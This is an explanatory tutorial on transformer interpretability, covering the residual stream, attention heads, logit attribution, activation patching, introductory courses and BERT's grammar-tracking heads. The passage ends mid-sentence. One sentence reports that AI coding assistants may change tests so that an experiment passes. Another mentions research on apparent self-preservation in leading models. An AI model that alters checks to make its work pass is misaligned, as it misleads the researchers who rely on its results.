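# Transformer interpretability for newcomers: what attention patterns and the residual stream can show

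## How a transformer language model works and how its parts are inspected

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called weights, with no record of what each one is for. Researchers try to turn these weights into an explanation a person can follow. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code.

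Much interpretability work concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Several basic methods for looking inside a transformer rely on the fact that its parts add their results to a shared running total, which a researcher can split back into each part's contribution. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has few enough parts to make this easy to see.

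### From a prompt to a prediction

Before a transformer language model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A demonstration of TransformerLens, a software library for examining these models, uses the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", which an English reader would continue with "Mary". The prompt becomes sixteen tokens, preceded by a special marker for the start of the text. Each word in it is a single token that includes any space before it, so " Mary" with its space is one vocabulary entry. Rarer words are split into several tokens; in Nanda's example, " antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five.

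A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The table in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* has 50,257 rows, one per token, with 768 numbers in each, which are GPT-2 small's dimensions. GPT-2 adds a second vector of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position in the text. Without it, the two occurrences of " John" would start out with identical vectors. At this stage the vector at the last position encodes only the token " to" and its position, with no information about John, Mary or milk.

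Twelve layers follow, each with an attention part, made of twelve attention heads, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and in GPT-2 they can only draw on the current position and earlier ones. Any information about the word "Mary" that affects the final prediction must therefore have passed through at least one head. The MLP works on each position separately. It uses a matrix multiplication to turn the position's 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and uses a second matrix multiplication to turn the results back into 768 numbers.

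*Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a clearer picture of the MLP by presenting it as a list of independent neurons. Each neuron has an input direction and an output direction, both of length 768. The neuron takes the dot product of the current vector with its input direction (multiply the matching entries, then add up the products), passes the result through the non-linear function, and scales its output direction by the number that function returns. The MLP's output is the sum of the scaled output directions of all 3,072 neurons.

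The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix that holds a vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the TransformerLens demonstration, " Mary" ranks first, with a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%.

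Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all 50,257 logits would leave every probability unchanged. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. A token with a logit 2 below that of " Mary" would be *e*² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than " Mary", giving it a probability of about 9.5% here.

The model produces a full set of logits at every position. At " bottle", for example, the logits score the candidates for the next token. This tends to surprise people who know language models only from chat windows. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who were confused by this point. To generate longer text, the surrounding program picks a next token from the logits at the last position, appends it to the input and runs the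 model again.

Larger models of the same family keep the plan and change the sizes. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and vectors of length 12,288.

### The residual stream as a running sum

No layer in this design replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result on. Written out for one position in one layer:

stream after attention = stream before + sum of the twelve head outputs

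stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP output

This accumulating vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on the stream and describes it as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing itself. If we expand the two lines above through all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, the final stream at any position is, apart from some constant bias terms, a sum of 158 vectors: the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

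The phrase "each part reads from the stream and adds to it" is close to a literal description of the mathematics. A head or an MLP first reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which amounts to taking a set of dot products with it. At the end, it multiplies its result by another matrix, to bring it back to length 768, and adds it to the stream. Made of Bugs writes a whole transformer as a short program in which a state vector allows only two operations, a query (a dot product) and an update (an addition). Because nothing overwrites the stream, a result from layer 2 is still there for layer 9 to use, unless some component in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons clear out what earlier components wrote in this way.

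Standard code hides the additive structure by appearing to blend the heads together. It lays the twelve heads' results end to end, 64 numbers from each, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 rows, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the twelve products gives the same result. This lets us treat "the output of head 7 in layer 9" as a definite vector. Elhage and colleagues had already made this rearrangement. McCormick (2025), in the tutorial series *Patterns and Messages*, argues that the usual presentation reflects what runs fast on a graphics processor, and that giving each head its own output matrix from the start would make attention much easier to teach.

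This picture has practical limits. The individual entries of the stream have no particular meaning, because the model would behave identically if someone rotated the whole space and every matrix to match. It therefore makes sense to look for directions in the stream rather than individual entries. The stream is also crowded. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, plus the heads, all writing into 768 dimensions, so many of them must write along overlapping directions. Finally, although the sum is exact, its terms depend on one another. The MLP in layer 6, for example, computes its output from a stream that already contains everything layers 1 to 5 added, so removing one term from an early layer will change most of the later ones.

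### One attention head: where it looks and what it copies

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, as a row of 768 numbers. A head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each take 768 numbers down to 64, and W_O takes 64 back up to 768. For a current position i and any position j up to and including i, the head computes a score, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to form its output:

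score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √64

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (sum of e^score(i, k) over all k ≤ i)

output(i) = (sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × x_j W_V) W_O

The vector x_i W_Q is the query of position i, x_j W_K is the key of position j, and x_j W_V is the value of position j. The second line is the softmax again, over positions instead of vocabulary entries, so the weights at each current position are positive and add up to 1. For example, if a head has only three positions to draw on and their scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The attention pattern is the full table of weights, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it draws from. Most people see this picture first when they look inside a transformer.

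The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their combined matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit (the superscript means that rows and columns are swapped). Likewise, the value and output matrices only ever act one after the other, as W_V W_O, called the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head writes into the stream at position i for each position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe the two as completely separable and illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to store every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, ignoring normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax was the only non-linear step and its results are now constants.

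Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head in a one-layer model can make a characteristic kind of error. If a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK circuit must make "in" and "at" attend to the earlier "keep", and its OV circuit must turn "keep" into higher logits for "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, regardless of which word attends to it, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this sort in the weights of their one-layer models.

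An attention pattern therefore shows only half of what a head does. A weight of 0.79 on a position does not show what the OV circuit takes from there or how large the resulting vector is. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that weights alone do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. The column labels can also mislead. They name tokens, but a head reads from the residual stream at a position, and after a few layers the stream there contains much besides the token. In Nanda's example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at "in" attends to the position of "Tower" and may copy the fact that the building is in Paris, which earlier layers have put there. It need not copy anything about the word "tower". From the second layer on, a head can also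 read the output of earlier heads, so heads can work in combination.

### Splitting a prediction into direct contributions

The unembedding is a set of dot products, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Call the terms of the final stream at the last position c₁, c₂, and so on, one for each component, and let u_Mary and u_John be the unembedding directions of the two names. Then

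logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (c₁ + c₂ + …) · u_Mary − (c₁ + c₂ + …) · u_John

= c₁ · (u_Mary − u_John) + c₂ · (u_Mary − u_John) + …

Each term on the last line is one component's contribution, and the terms add up to the whole difference. Calculating these contributions is called direct logit attribution. A researcher runs the model once, saves the vector each component added at the last position, and takes the dot product of each of these vectors with the same fixed direction.

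The arithmetic can be done by hand for a model with two dimensions instead of 768 and three components instead of 158. In this example, the embedding contributes (1, 0), a head contributes (0, 2), and an MLP contributes (1, 0). The direction for "Mary" is (1, 2) and the direction for "John" is (2, 0), so Mary minus John is (−1, 2).

| Component | Adds to the stream | To the "Mary" logit | To the "John" logit | To Mary minus John |
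|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Head | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| MLP | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The difference of 2 makes "Mary" *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "John", and only the head favours "Mary" over "John". The MLP's row shows why researchers prefer the difference to a single logit. The MLP raises the score of "Mary" by 1 but that of "John" by 2, so it favours the wrong name, even though the "Mary" column alone would suggest that it favours the right one.

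Nanda points out another advantage of the logit difference, which is that it exactly equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, and log-probability is what training works on. The two differences are equal because the softmax that turns logits into probabilities has the same denominator for every token, so the denominator cancels when two tokens are compared. Comparing two names also removes everything the names share, such as whatever made the model favour a name over "the" or "her". A preference unrelated to the sentence can still affect the result if, say, "John" is the more common name in the training text. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged corrects for this bias, because it counts once for the right answer and once against it.

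Measuring how much the probability of "Mary" falls without a given component can hide that component's contribution. Nanda has an example of this too. If a hundred components each add 1 to the logit of the right token, that logit is 100, while the next best token's is 0. Removing any one component lowers the logit to 99 but leaves the probability indistinguishable from 1. Judged by probability, none of the components would appear to matter, even though each contributes an equal share of the logit.

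A researcher can divide the sum further, into contributions from single neurons and from single positions within a head, using formulas given by Ferrando and colleagues. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its output direction with the token's direction. A position's contribution depends on the attention weight and on the OV circuit's output for the residual stream at that position. On the store prompt, one could calculate how much of a head's push towards "Mary" came from the position of the word "Mary" and how much came from other positions.

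The worked example leaves out layer normalisation. In GPT-2, a normalisation step comes before every attention part, every MLP and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Only the division causes a problem for the derivation. The divisor depends on the whole stream, so doubling the stream does not double the output, and the share of one component depends on all the others. Researchers usually deal with this by recording the divisor from the actual run and holding it fixed while they split the sum. Normalisation then becomes a linear map plus a constant, which one can merge into the unembedding, and the contributions add up again, but only for that run. The fixed divisor can also produce errors once somebody removes a component. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, do not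 subtract the mean but still divide, so they need the same precaution.

### Ablation and activation patching

Attribution describes a run that has already happened. Interventions change the run and record what becomes of the output.

An ablation removes a component's output and runs the rest of the model as usual. A zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is simple, but zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal use. Nanda observes that if an entry always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero could wreck the model's performance on every task, even those unrelated to the component. A mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of texts. This is safer, but the average can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if the outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the centre. A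 resampled ablation substitutes the component's output on another text, so the inserted value is at least one the model does produce.

In activation patching, the experimenter deliberately chooses the other text. They run the model on a source prompt and save its internal values, then run it on a destination prompt that differs in one respect, overwriting one chosen value with the saved one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the destination prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". If the source is "The Louvre is in", a shift towards "Paris" points to values that carry the identity of the landmark. If the source is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would locate where the model keeps track of the language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." would locate what determines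 which fact about the building the model gives. A plain ablation would disturb all three kinds of information at once.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the size of the shift with the logit difference, in part because it can also detect components that make the model less likely to give the right answer.

The direction of the copy determines what the experiment tests. Denoising copies a value from a run on the clean prompt, which gives the right answer, into a run on the altered prompt. It tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a value from the altered run into the clean one, and tests whether the clean value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that the tests can give different results. If a result needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore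 it, but noising A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the result, but noising A has no effect because B is still there. In either case, a researcher who ran only one of the tests could miss a component.

These definitions have stayed stable as the methods spread to other kinds of models. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for inspecting reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. It uses noising by default, offers denoising as the counterpart, and provides zero ablation for when no pair of contrasting inputs exists. Its documentation warns that replacing activations with zeros inherently takes the model outside its normal range.

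### Present, contributing, needed

The methods support three different claims, and much confusion about interpretability results comes from running them together.

To support a claim that some information is present at a given place in the model, researchers classically train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the residual stream at some layer. If the probe does well on new examples, the stream carries something correlated with the property. Decoding a middle layer's stream into words gives the same type of evidence. Neither method shows that the model uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues state that even a highly accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The stream holds a lot of information, and a probe has its own training data, so it can learn to detect things that no later component reads.

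Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct contribution to an output, meaning only its effect along the path from the component through the running sum to the unembedding. It leaves out any effect the component has through later components that read its output, which may be the only effect an early component has. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Direct logit attribution assigns the whole contribution to the neuron and none to the head, even though the circuit can't produce "Prize" without the head.

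Showing that the behaviour depends on the component requires an intervention. Ablation and patching measure the component's total effect, which includes its direct effect and its effects through later components. In the small example from the table, this total can differ greatly from the head's direct contribution of 4. Suppose the MLP comes after the head and reads what the head wrote. If zero-ablating the head leaves the MLP's output unchanged, the logit difference drops from 2 to −2, a fall of 4 that matches the direct contribution. Now suppose that, without the head's output, the MLP adds (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The stream becomes (1, 1), "Mary" scores 3 and "John" 2, and the difference falls by only 1. The original run, and so the attribution table, is the same in both cases. Real models do contain components that compensate in this way when another is disabled, so a weak response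 to ablation is poor evidence that a component did nothing in the normal run.

A claim that a model's output depends on a component is also always relative to the prompts being compared. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that distinguish the two people. The components that lead the model to answer with a country at all behave the same way in both runs, so copying their activations across changes nothing. The experiment does not detect them, even though both answers depend on them.

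## What the introductory courses teach

Newcomers can learn these methods from several free courses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, and anyone can work through its exercises online. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote a self-study guide, most of which dates from September 2025. Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course has public tutorials. The three overlap a good deal. Nanda sends his readers to ARENA's exercises, and both he and the Northeastern teachers point students to the primer by Ferrando and colleagues. They differ more in which topics come first and in how soon students have to question a result.

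### What comes first

ARENA's interpretability chapter had twelve sets of exercises in August 2026, according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda's (2026) log of working through them alone. Students first build a transformer from scratch. They then look for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, and analyse the QK and OV circuits of attention heads. Kaieda notes that the code repository marks everything after these two sets as optional, though ARENA's website does not. *Unit 2*, an apparently older listing by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, has the same division, with two core units and six optional ones.

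Four of the optional sets concern what a model's internal vectors encode:

- A linear probe is the simplest version of the classifier described earlier. It takes the dot product of an activation with one learned direction and predicts a property of the text from the result. Students replicate work by Marks and Tegmark that found a clean linear separation between true and false statements.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model is writing, in order to change what it writes.
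- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable thing.
- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations.

Two more sets cover circuits. One covers the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between names, and the other covers circuits whose parts are directions from sparse autoencoders. The last four use small models with artificial tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance or predicting moves in the board game Othello. *New ARENA material*, which announced several of these sets in early 2026, estimates one or two days of work for each and lists only the transformer-building set as a general prerequisite.

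Nanda wants people to spend much less time on exercises. He recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, the student should drop the project unless it is going well. He considers four techniques essential: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (using them, not training them), and maximally activating examples. Maximally activating examples are the texts in a large collection to which a neuron or a learned direction responds most strongly. A researcher reads them and guesses what they have in common.

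Nanda lists direct logit attribution and steering as only "nice to have". In his practice exercise for steering, the student averages the residual stream at a middle layer separately over 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The student adds the difference to the stream while GPT-2 small generates text, and has another language model rate how happy the results sound.

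The first technique in Northeastern University's course is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. *Week 1* uses the example "Miles Davis plays the", for which the decoded word changes over the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally "trumpet". The teachers then give a more striking case, in which a model translating from French to Chinese seems to pass through English, and ask what this proves. Students have to design experiments that would distinguish internal use of English from two other explanations, a decoder biased towards English tokens and a quirk of tokenization. The course doesn't introduce causal interventions until week 5.

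I think this is a good order for teaching caution, but it delays the point at which students can test a hunch. A student who starts with patching, as Nanda's list would allow, can do that in the first week.

### A first session with TransformerLens

Most of these exercises run on TransformerLens, the library Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic because he found the free tools so poor. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows a first session. The student loads GPT-2 small with one line of code and runs it on a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper. A second command runs the model again and caches its activations, saving every internal value. The sentence has 33 tokens, so the first layer's attention patterns are twelve tables of 33 by 33 numbers, which a plotting tool draws as grids.

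Next the student adds a hook, a function that the library calls at a chosen point in the computation. The hook receives the value the model has just computed and can return a different one. In the notebook, it sets one first-layer head's value vectors to zero, which is called a zero ablation. The model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next tokens, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. This means the model gives the correct token a probability about 4.3 times lower, on geometric average. That is a large effect for one head out of 144, but a zero ablation on a single sentence is weak evidence about what the head does.

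The notebook's text also describes removing head 7, but the code removes head 8, so a student who copies the description into their notes will record the wrong head. If the code crashes during a run, a hook may stay attached and alter every later experiment without warning until the student resets the model.

The notebook's code predates the current major version of TransformerLens. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, April 2026) announced a new way of loading models. Earlier versions reimplemented every model inside the library, which was slow work and introduced bugs. The new loader wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, and supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Old notebooks will keep working throughout version 3.

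Older tutorials were written for the old TransformerLens loader, which automatically merged the learned weights of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who loads a model the new way and then follows an old recipe for direct logit attribution will use the wrong output directions, and the contributions will not add up to the logit difference. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model fixes this, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

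Some tools need no code. Northeastern's students use a logit lens workbench from the research platform NDIF, where they pick a model, type a prompt and get a heatmap of the words decoded at each layer. In one exercise, they type "I used to be a banker, but I lost", with and without other puns in front, and look for the layer at which "interest" appears. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the directions that sparse autoencoders have found. It also has attribution graphs, which show how internal features influenced one another as the model produced an output. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* describes how ARENA's students rebuild the parts of a dashboard like Neuronpedia's themselves. Nanda suggests using Neuronpedia's graphs to form a hypothesis about a small Google model, then checking it by other means, such as changing the prompt.

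### Why the models are small and the tasks invented

GPT-2 small is seven years old and not suited to practical work, but it remains popular in teaching because it takes little compute to run. Nanda thinks a student exploring a problem should produce a new plot every few minutes, which is only possible if each experiment takes seconds. Kaieda ran the toy-model exercises on an ordinary laptop processor, but warns that some of the sparse autoencoder exercises use larger models and may need a rented graphics card.

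The advantage of invented tasks is that the teacher knows the right answer. In modular arithmetic, for example, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A student can list every possible input, compute every correct output, and check a proposed explanation against all of them, which no one can do for a task like "write a helpful reply". Invented tasks are good for learning to code an intervention and to notice when an explanation fails.

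The courses can also leave a student expecting too much, because somebody has already picked a task on which the method works, found the answer and debugged the notebook. Nanda says that in real projects he often spends more than half the time trying to work out what is going on. He is known partly for his work on modular arithmetic, but he no longer recommends such research. The field already knows that models trained on artificial tasks are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models. He also thinks many existing methods need rethinking because today's leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

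ARENA has responded to some of this in its newer chapter on alignment science, which includes exercises on reasoning models. One exercise gives students a failed steering experiment and asks them to find out why it failed. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wants students to see how this kind of work goes wrong, partly because AI coding assistants can write a decent first version of an experiment but may later change the tests so that it passes.

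### The argument over complete reverse engineering

The courses' account of what interpretability is for has also changed. In his glossary, Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. By September 2025 he defined it more loosely, as any attempt to understand a model by using its internals, and he called the dream of completely reverse engineering a model "basically doomed".

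Nanda's reasons come from how the research went. Researchers could find a small set of heads that carried out a task, but the next step was rarely obvious, because individual heads and layers did not each have one meaning and the mechanism was usually messier than the first account of it. Nanda worked on sparse autoencoders, which were supposed to provide cleaner units, and concluded that they had not changed the field as he had hoped. He now thinks a model has some understandable high-level structure, which drives its important actions, plus a very long tail of increasingly specialised rules of thumb. For practical purposes, such as detecting whether a model is lying, he thinks researchers can mostly ignore the tail.

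That picture also supplies the best argument for continuing with the older aim. Nanda accepts that anyone who wants guarantees, or claims to understand most of a model, cannot ignore the tail. A rare and dangerous behaviour might depend on a specialised rule that a high-level account leaves out. Defenders of the older aim can add that the failures so far count against particular units of analysis, such as heads and sparse autoencoder directions, and that better units may exist. Nanda still encourages work on attribution graphs and on substantially different ways of decomposing a model. But the case for the older aim is weak because it relies on methods that do not exist yet, while Nanda can point to useful results from partial understanding.

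The current TransformerLens README still gives the older aim, reverse engineering, as the field's goal. But ARENA's outline for the course that began on 5 October 2026 lists "pragmatic interpretability" among the week's topics. The outline omits sparse autoencoders, which were on the summer list, though the exercises on them are still available.

### Scepticism and negative results

Nanda's advice on testing ideas holds whichever side is right about reverse engineering. He tells students to treat every result as false until proven otherwise, and to be most suspicious of the exciting ones. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be wrong, then design experiments to check them. They should compare their method with simple baselines, read their data and show that they have not cherry-picked examples. He recommends trying the obvious thing first. In one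 project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, researchers answered the question by varying the prompts and reading the models' reasoning, without examining the internals.

He considers a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result much better than a poorly supported positive one, and says he often thinks well of people who publish the former. Beginners often make the mistake of grasping at any positive finding because they assume nothing else is worth sharing.

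### How well students learn

The best available evidence comes from ARENA's own surveys. ARENA asked 26 participants in its summer 2026 cohort to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the programme. Their average rating for mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 (6.3 elsewhere in the report), and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. The 29 participants in the winter cohort reported a larger rise in interpretability, from 3.7 to 7.0.

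These numbers show that people left feeling more capable. They are weak evidence of skill, since participants rated themselves, there was no comparison group, and ARENA had selected the participants from 571 applicants, partly through a coding test. Someone who has just spent a day reproducing a known circuit will naturally feel confident about circuits but may still be unable to tell a real one from a spurious one. Participants guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks instead of five. One thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, rather than the speed.

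There is even less evidence for the other two routes. Nanda reports that newcomers he mentors often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But they go through a selective full-time programme with weekly supervision, so their success is weak evidence of what someone could achieve by following the guide alone. Northeastern's tutorial page gives no results for its students. No published study appears to test what students of any of these courses can do afterwards.

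Teachers also disagree about how much of the work students should do by hand. ARENA used to advise against coding assistants, but McDougall now leans towards letting students use them to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Nanda would let learners use a chatbot as a tutor but not copy code from it. Kaieda used an AI coding assistant and still got stuck, mostly on keeping track of what each array dimension represented and much less often on the mathematics.

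## Attention heads that follow grammar in BERT

Google released BERT, a transformer built for analysing text, in 2018. Its main training task is to fill in blanked-out words, so its attention heads can use positions both before and after the current one. The base version has twelve layers of twelve heads, like GPT-2 small. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared all 144 heads with the grammar of English sentences. BERT's training data contained no grammatical labels, so a head that reliably links objects to their verbs must have learned to do so as a by-product of filling in blanks.

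### Scoring a head against a grammatical relation

For a general survey, Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random stretches of Wikipedia, each at most 128 tokens long, and saved every attention pattern. To study grammar, they used Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, whose grammatical markup links each word to the word that governs it. In "She ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "apple" as its determiner.

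The markup covers whole words, but BERT splits about 8% of them into several tokens. The researchers therefore added up the attention going to the pieces of a word and averaged the attention coming from them. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They scored every head in both directions, from the dependent word to the governing word and the reverse. This procedure needs no training, so it avoids the worry that a probe has learned the grammar itself.

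A head can still score well without following grammar, because many relations have a typical distance. The verb in "ate the apple" is two words to the left of its object. A rule that always picks the word two places to the left finds the right verb for 40.0% of direct objects. Clark and colleagues set each relation's best head beside the best rule of this kind:

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
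|---|---|---|
| Direct object ("ate the **apple**") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition ("in the **house**") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Determiner ("**the** apple") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary ("**was** eaten") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Verb particle ("give **up**") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Subject ("**she** ate") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("**apple** tree") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

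The highest score in the table, 99.1% for verb particles, is one of the less impressive results, since the offset rule already gets 91.4%. The 0.2-point lead for nouns that modify nouns means nothing, because each head score is the best of 288 (144 heads in two directions). But picking the best of 288 cannot explain the 47-point lead for direct objects, so the head for that relation does track it.

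No single head comes close to parsing a sentence, as the bottom row shows. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier that combined the patterns of all the heads with a standard set of word vectors, and it found the governing word 77% of the time. The same classifier reached only 30% on a copy of BERT with random weights above its embeddings, and a network given just the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%. So BERT's attention patterns contain a good deal of grammar, spread over many heads.

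The survey of Wikipedia text casts some doubt on the idea that heads mainly follow grammar. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the two separator tokens, which mark the ends of BERT's two text segments. If all 128 tokens in the input got equal attention, these two would get about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to a separator as a null operation when its usual function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for instance, words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. The researchers also measured how much BERT's loss changes when each attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators makes very little difference, which supports their explanation, though only for small changes. They doubt that the separators instead collect a summary of the text for other heads to use, because heads at the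 separator positions put over 90% of their attention on the separators themselves.

The grammar scores exclude the separators. A head could therefore put most of a word's attention on a separator and a little on the verb, and still count as finding the verb. Clark and colleagues report that including the separators does not significantly change the accuracy of most heads.

### From weights to pictures

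Most people encounter these patterns through a visualization tool. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced one called BertViz, which has three views. The first shows the sentence in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines represent larger attention weights. The second view shows thumbnails of every head at once, and the third shows how the entries of the query and key vectors produce a single attention score.

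Vig gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". The model's continuations fit this pattern. After "He", for example, it generated a sentence in which the doctor questions a female nurse. Vig suggests that the head links pronouns to nouns by the nouns' perceived gender, and that the attention viewer could help locate a source of bias.

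The lines come from the QK circuit alone, so they don't show what this head copies from "nurse" or whether any later component uses it. They therefore don't establish that the head causes the biased continuation. Vig would like the tool to display value vectors in future, and he notes that attention may be of limited use in explaining individual predictions. Patching the head's output between the "She" and "He" runs would test whether the head causes that continuation.

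Browsing heads in BertViz makes the temptation worse because the tool draws attention lines from every token, and a reader looking for pronoun resolution among 144 patterns will probably find a head that resembles it. BertViz has no equivalent of the fixed-offset rule to show how much of the resemblance comes from distance.

Pictures are better at suggesting hypotheses to test. In another GPT-2 head, Vig saw attention fade steadily with distance. The third view showed that the query vectors were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the pattern seemed to depend on position and hardly on the words. Anyone can test that hypothesis on other sentences. A later viewer, *AttentionViz* (2023), plots a head's queries and keys together to show trends across inputs, so one well-chosen example is less likely to mislead readers.

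### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before BERT, researchers were already using attention to explain individual predictions. They would shade the words of a film review, with darker shading for higher attention weights. If "waste" was the darkest word, it seemed to be the reason the model had classified the review as negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption, mainly on recurrent networks. These networks process the text one word at a time, here in both directions, and produce a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average.

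If attention weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and with the effect of deleting each word. On their scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement with gradients averaged about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

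They then changed only the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. In many cases the prediction hardly moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Next they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, they found weights that favoured "was" instead of "waste" and gave practically the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for it. One exception was hospital records that the model classed as diabetic, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few telltale words decide it.

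Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing but objected to their altered attention weights. A trained network computes these weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any network would produce such weights. It is also unsurprising that alternatives exist, because the network reduces a review, 179 tokens long on average, to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation among several.

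They ran four tests of their own on the same kind of network:

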